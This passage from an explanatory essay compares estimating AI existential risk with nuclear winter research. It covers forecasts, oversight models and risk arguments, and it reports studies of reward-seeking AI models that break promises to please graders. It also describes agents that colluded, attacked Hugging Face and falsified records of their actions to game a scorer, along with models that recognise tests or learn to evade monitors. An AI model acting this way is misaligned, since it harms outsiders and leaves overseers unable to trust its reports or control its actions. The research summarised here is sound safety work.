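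*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model should match past data, and suggests that titotal sometimes asked for too much. Guessing an unmeasured factor is acceptable in itself, and Toon and colleagues did the same with rain. But titotal was right to criticise the accelerating curve. Another curve with the same number of adjustable parameters fitted the data about equally well, but gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, while the forecasters' type of curve gave an infinite one. The forecasters therefore relied on their judgement, not the data, to choose between them. The criticism does less to weaken the broader expectation of rapid progress, because even the average pace since 2019 would reach the ten-year target by 2035.

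Cowen praised titotal's critique and thought the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal, but review at Science did not prevent TTAPS from overestimating the cold. Publishing the code probably helped more. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another user described trying the code and setting the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero, before the critique appeared.

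A forecast with dates can also be checked against events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecasters then shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said their evidence had improved.

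Even a perfect forecast of that milestone would not give the probability of a catastrophe. METR's measurements help predict how capable AI systems will be, but whether people could control those systems depends on the questions Carlsmith had to answer by judgement.

### A mathematical model of oversight

Some researchers have now written equations for control as well. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race between the capability of AI systems, *A*, and people's capacity to oversee them, *S*. AI does the research in both areas. In one example, people move AI labour to oversight as *A* grows, leaving a share of 1/√*A* for capability research. When *A* has grown from 1 to 100, oversight receives 90% of the labour.

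This is just enough to prevent a runaway explosion in capability, which grows exponentially instead:

*rate of growth of A = A*

Oversight becomes harder to improve as it advances. Once it receives nearly all the labour, its growth is approximately

*rate of growth of S = A / S*

Multiplying both sides by *S* shows that *S*² grows about twice as fast as *A*, so in the long run *S* is roughly √(2*A*). A hundredfold increase in capability therefore brings only a tenfold increase in oversight, even though people in this example devote almost all their AI labour to oversight.

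The model meets one of Cowen's conditions, because anyone can inspect and change its assumptions. It has not yet been tested against data, which was his other condition. The paper acknowledges that it assumes *S*/*A* measures whether oversight is adequate. The result also depends on how much each extra unit of oversight research achieves and how quickly the problems get harder. With more favourable values for these, oversight could keep up, and the paper recommends measuring both.

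### Why soot is easier to predict

Even if oversight could be measured well, AI would still differ in kind from soot, because an AI system with the wrong aims might try to get round each obstacle that people put in its way. Soot does not plan, and it absorbs sunlight and rises whether or not anyone is watching. Carlsmith draws the same contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. In July 2026 Tegmark told Democracy Now that AI systems now have goals they can "actively go out and pursue". OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its experimental agents had hacked into other companies' systems during what was meant to be a controlled test.

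Planning also makes past data less useful. Smoke from the 2017 wildfires is useful evidence about smoke from a city because both obey the same physics, but a system that plans may act differently when its situation changes. Carlsmith describes how a system with long-term aims could have good reason to behave well for a long time after its release, until seeking power became worth the risk of being caught. Until then, its record would look the same as a safe system's. Researchers run experiments on AI systems partly to tell the two apart.

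Developers fix faults, governments pass laws, and companies cut corners when a rival gets ahead, so a warning about AI can change the outcome it predicts. A warning about nuclear winter can also do this, but once the smoke is in the stratosphere, people's decisions affect how many people starve and not how much the ground cools. With AI, people and systems could keep reacting to each other at every stage.

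This makes AI harder to predict, but not necessarily more dangerous. People can retrain AI systems or refuse to buy them, but they have no such influence over soot. Cowen's two suggestions to Hendrycks were about this kind of influence. A model that included AI systems' strategies but left out people's responses would exaggerate the risk.

### Tegmark's call for a calculation

Tegmark thinks AI companies should attempt the calculation despite these difficulties. In 2025 he asked them to estimate the "Compton constant". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, defines this as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb. Before the first test in 1945, scientists on that project calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire.

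According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". His calculation for a highly advanced AI came to 90%, about 18 times Carlsmith's first estimate. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, this would create political pressure for safety rules.

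*AI Firms Urged to Assess Risks to Prevent Loss of Control* (Improve the News, 2025) presents the opposing view that extinction from AI is highly improbable and that talking about it distracts people from disinformation and fraud. But "highly improbable" is also an estimate, and it is fair to ask what it is based on.

Regulators in other dangerous industries normally set numerical limits on risk. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight, and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. Aircraft fly often enough for regulators to count accidents, and engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves separately. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb had never seen an atomic explosion, but they could calculate how fast a fire in the air would lose its heat.

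An AI company would have to fill in something more like Carlsmith's table, and it would have a commercial reason to choose low numbers, so the percentage it published would be of little use by itself. The assumptions behind it would be more useful, because critics could examine them as titotal examined *AI 2027*, and a company that gave the third premise a probability of 5% would have to explain why.

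### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

A probability also doesn't specify what kind of disaster people should expect. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack responded to the 2023 statement that placed extinction from AI beside nuclear war. They thought the comparison with a sudden nuclear attack belonged to the early Cold War and ignored later changes in how people understood nuclear dangers. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear winter, which was one of those changes.

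The comparison with nuclear winter captures how harm can spread from one system to another, but it fits less well with how the harm begins. Nuclear winter needs a single trigger, a war that everyone would notice, and the sky would darken within weeks. The AI harms in the comparison, such as disinformation and distrust, build up over years, which gives societies time to respond. Researchers can also trace the effects of nuclear winter from soot to reduced sunlight to lost calories, but they have no comparable way to estimate deaths from synthetic media.

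Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses the more precise terms "decisive" and "accumulative" risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking control, that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". These disruptions include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, which people usually treat as social problems separate from extinction.

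Nuclear winter and accumulative risk both involve a trigger and a spreading series of failures, but in opposite orders. A nuclear war would come before the failures, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk the failures come first, until even a modest shock could cause collapse. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe harms closer to the early stages of accumulative risk than to a nuclear winter.

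The order affects what governments should do. They can prevent a nuclear winter by preventing one kind of event. If the accumulative account of AI is right, stopping a single shock would leave a weakened society exposed to the next one, so governments would also have to repair the damage from earlier harms. They would have trouble judging how urgent the repairs were, because without an estimate of the critical threshold it is hard to tell a society that is coping from one that is close to collapse. Sagan gave a crude range for his threshold. Kasirzadeh lists what an estimate for AI would need, including historical trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but does not propose a value.

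### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that helped develop American nuclear strategy, published *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, had looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. They began with the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

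Vermeer concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if AI somehow launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the species. Aiming the weapons at the places with the most fuel would still put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

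AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon but is making it more likely that people will. If so, AI would increase the chance of a nuclear winter without changing anything in the climate models.

Vermeer's team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone, and that AI could be used to spread them. Vermeer therefore concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, though not impossible.

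His method is closer to a climate model than Carlsmith's is. Warheads, ash and survivors are physical quantities that the team could compare with known limits. This was possible because the team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, which left out most of what Carlsmith had to judge.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that once people have lost control, an AI system would not need to kill everyone in a single attack. It could force some people to kill others or to build weapons for it, and take as long as it liked. This reply assumes that AI can gain lasting control, which is the most disputed part of the argument. But it identifies a limit of Vermeer's study, since people could permanently lose control of the future while billions of them were still alive.

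## What can be tested before a catastrophe happens

Carlsmith had to judge how hard it would be to keep AI systems under control, but researchers can now also run experiments. They can train a system, put it in a difficult situation thousands of times and count how often it responds in a given way, which nobody can do with a nuclear war. However, the systems they can test are not the superhuman ones that the extinction argument is about, so AI researchers, like nuclear winter researchers, still have to reason from small events to a very large one.

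### How far the evidence has to stretch

Scientists can test parts of the nuclear winter theory separately. The 2017 wildfires provided a test of self-lofting, in which smoke absorbs sunlight, heats up and rises, but the wars in the famine study involve about 800 to 25,000 times as much soot. Scientists can use volcanic eruptions to study how the climate and living things respond to a sudden loss of sunlight, but eruptions reveal little about self-lofting because volcanic particles mostly reflect light. The National Academies committee found that most research on ecosystems concerns slow warming over a century, and that few groups have studied sudden cooling.

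| | Nuclear winter | AI existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can test | Smoke, fires and climate models, separately | Whole AI systems, repeatedly |
| What they cannot test | A war that burns many cities | A system far more capable than people |
| What connects the two | The same physics at both scales | Trends and judgement |
| Whether the thing tested can react to the test | No | Yes |

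AI researchers have much better access to the systems they study than nuclear winter researchers do. But they have weaker reason to think their results will apply at a larger scale, because no physical law connects the behaviour of today's systems to that of a superintelligence.

Nielsen describes another obstacle to proving the danger from AI. The most convincing evidence would be a detailed, workable route to extinction, but publishing one would make extinction more likely. Any route that people can describe in detail also does not require superhuman intelligence, so it would not show what a superintelligence could add. Nuclear winter researchers can publish their evidence without adding to the danger, because a better estimate of the soot from a burning city does not help anyone start a war.

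### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Companies train AI models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

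To tell them apart, researchers from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research changed what a model believed about its grader (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They generated thousands of fictional news articles, memos and other documents and trained two copies of the model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

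The team did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both saved during one training run that included no safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

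A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking more promises when the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The late version had broken promises at nearly the same rate before reading the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that a late version's good behaviour may depend on what it expects the grader to reward.

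Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless habits, such as whether a model writes single or double quotation marks in its code. Averaged over 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. The relative influence of the other three changed little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to every document. The team also tested the method on models it had deliberately trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party but did poorly with the model trained to please users.

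The evidence comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on how a company trains its model. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could simply reflect a poor set-up.

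### Why reward-seeking might spread

Some researchers explain such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population:

*change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + change in transmission*

Here *z* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, *w* is the weight that training gives the answer, and *w̄* is the average weight. The covariance, *Cov(w, z)*, is positive if answers with the trait tend to score better. The last term covers changes in the trait as it passes from one round to the next.

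Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are tailored to please the grader, and that these score 0.9 on average while the others score 0.6. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its average score, the share of tailored answers rises from 20% to about 27% after one round and about 94% after ten. This happens even if nobody intends it, because tailored answers score higher.

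*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a small scale. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 of its internal features over 20 rounds. They left the part of the model that produces these features unchanged, so only selection could make a feature more or less common. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, but the size of the change varied.

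*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a broader framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

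In the example above, a trick that works on only one type of task can spread as fast as pleasing the grader if all ten rounds use that type. With ten different types, each such trick helps in only one round, while pleasing the grader helps in all of them. *Physics of RL* reports that, in a simplified simulation, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

Developers want varied training because it makes models more useful, so they could not easily avoid this pressure. But the same mathematics applies to good habits such as checking one's work, which also helps with many kinds of task. Honesty would spread too if honest answers reliably scored higher. The framework can help predict which traits will become common, but not how much harm a trait would do in a far more capable system.

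### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way,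 and hundreds of them attacked a company while trying to get around that check. According to a footnote in the full report from METR (2026), OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined it. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group cheat. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small trials, and agents that explained their interest in falsifying records wrote about fooling the scorer, not people.

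This is good evidence that current systems can pursue an aim their developers did not intend, work together on it and harm outsiders. But the aim was narrow, and the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July without having found a general way to fool the scorer. The investigation did not cover similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, although the investigators took no payment and reported no important removals beyond those noted in the text.

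Carlsmith's table shows how much such evidence could change an estimate of the overall risk. The evidence bears most directly on his premise that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, which he gave a probability of 40%. Raising that to 80% and leaving everything else unchanged would double his total from about 5% to about 10%. Even certainty about the premise would raise the total only to about 13%, because it also depends on whether misbehaving systems could do enormous damage and permanently take power from people, and the July attack provides little evidence about that.

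### Faults to fix or early signs

AI risk sceptics can explain the attack as bad engineering. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, says the recent break-ins by AI systems can be read as the result of "slapdash and incompetent" security and testing, or as a sign that the models are about to escape their makers' control. On the first reading, OpenAI should have isolated its agents properly and checked that their tasks were possible.

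OpenAI has since reported progress on the agents' behaviour as well. Based partly on the incident, it built a test of whether a model would go beyond its permitted target when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, while OpenAI reports a rate of 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

Other researchers are working on the training itself. Developers often use a monitor to catch cheating and lower the model's score, but this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This also prevented some cheating the monitor had missed, though they have tried it only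 on small models with simple monitors.

A score of zero is encouraging, but it does not rule out rare failures. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row. If a company ran 20,000 copies of that model once each, it could expect about 200 failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, also cautions that a model with no observed failures may not be reliable in every setting.

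AI risk advocates see the attack as an early sign of something worse. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a motive to do well in training and tests could eventually lead AI systems to take power from people, but calls its analysis "inherently speculative". Højmark and colleagues suggest this could start with a reward-seeking model trying to seize control of the process that scores it.

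Poor isolation explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried to break in. The sceptics are right that engineers can change both the isolation and the training. This is reassuring only if the fixes keep working as models become more capable, and one improved test result from the company that built the model is not enough to show that they will.

### Models that recognise tests

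A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which makes good results hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *m* when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, researchers will observe

*observed rate = (1 − q) × m*

With *m* at 10% and *q* at 80%, the model misbehaves in 2% of tests. If a newer model recognises 90% of them, the observed rate falls to 1%, even though it behaves no better. Researchers could correct for this if they knew *q*, but models do not always mention recognising a test. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that looked inside Claude Opus 4.8 for signs of unstated recognition. It found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's output mentioned grading.

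The problem also affects tests for reward-seeking. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model that looked loyal to users had decided to side with them because it thought graders would reward that choice. This is partly why the team changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the test, where a model might treat them as a trap. They are unsure whether the method will work on future models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

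The same difficulty affects the good results for GPT-6 Astra. Six days after publishing its safety report on the model, OpenAI added that readers should interpret the absence of observed failures alongside the limits of its monitoring and its findings on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). To judge the 0% result in the test based on the July attack, outsiders would need to know how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

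Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. A model might do something harmful because it takes the situation for a game, so some alarming test results may exaggerate the danger. The agents in July had identified the test as a test, and they attacked a real company to pass it.

### Findings that would change minds

Some of the most useful evidence about nuclear winter would come from ordinary building fires. If measurements showed that 0.5% of the fuel turns to soot instead of 2%, and better cloud models showed that 20% of the soot survives rain instead of 80%, an estimate of 150 Tg of soot would fall by a factor of 16, to about 9 Tg. People who expect billions of deaths from a large war would then have good reason to lower their estimates.

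Sceptics would have reason to reconsider if the measurements confirmed the 2% figure and several independent models still showed most of the soot reaching the stratosphere. Those models would first have to reproduce the height of smoke from real fires. The National Academies committee also recommended running climate models across the full plausible range of smoke properties, which would show whether severe cooling depends on a few unfavourable assumptions.

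To test the prediction about varied training in AI, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on many kinds of task and one on few, and measure reward-seeking in both. Advocates should worry less if the tendency did not grow with variety, or if it disappeared after ordinary safety training and did not reappear in more capable models from several companies. Sceptics should worry more if the tendency kept returning in new forms after each fix.

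After the July attack, METR listed questions it wants independent investigators to answer about such incidents, according to The Decoder. They include whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes deal with the cause. If investigators traced the attack to a few faulty training tasks, and removing them ended the behaviour even in unfamiliar settings, that would support the sceptics. Agents that tried to gain resources or avoid shutdown when no score was at stake would support the advocates much more strongly than agents trying to pass a test.

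Nielsen found that few people change their minds about the main question, which he thinks is often a sensible response to weak evidence. Better experiments could strengthen the evidence, but experiments on today's models can't directly show how a superintelligence would behave. Tests on more capable models would tell us more, but someone has to build those models first, and many advocates want companies to stop before building them.
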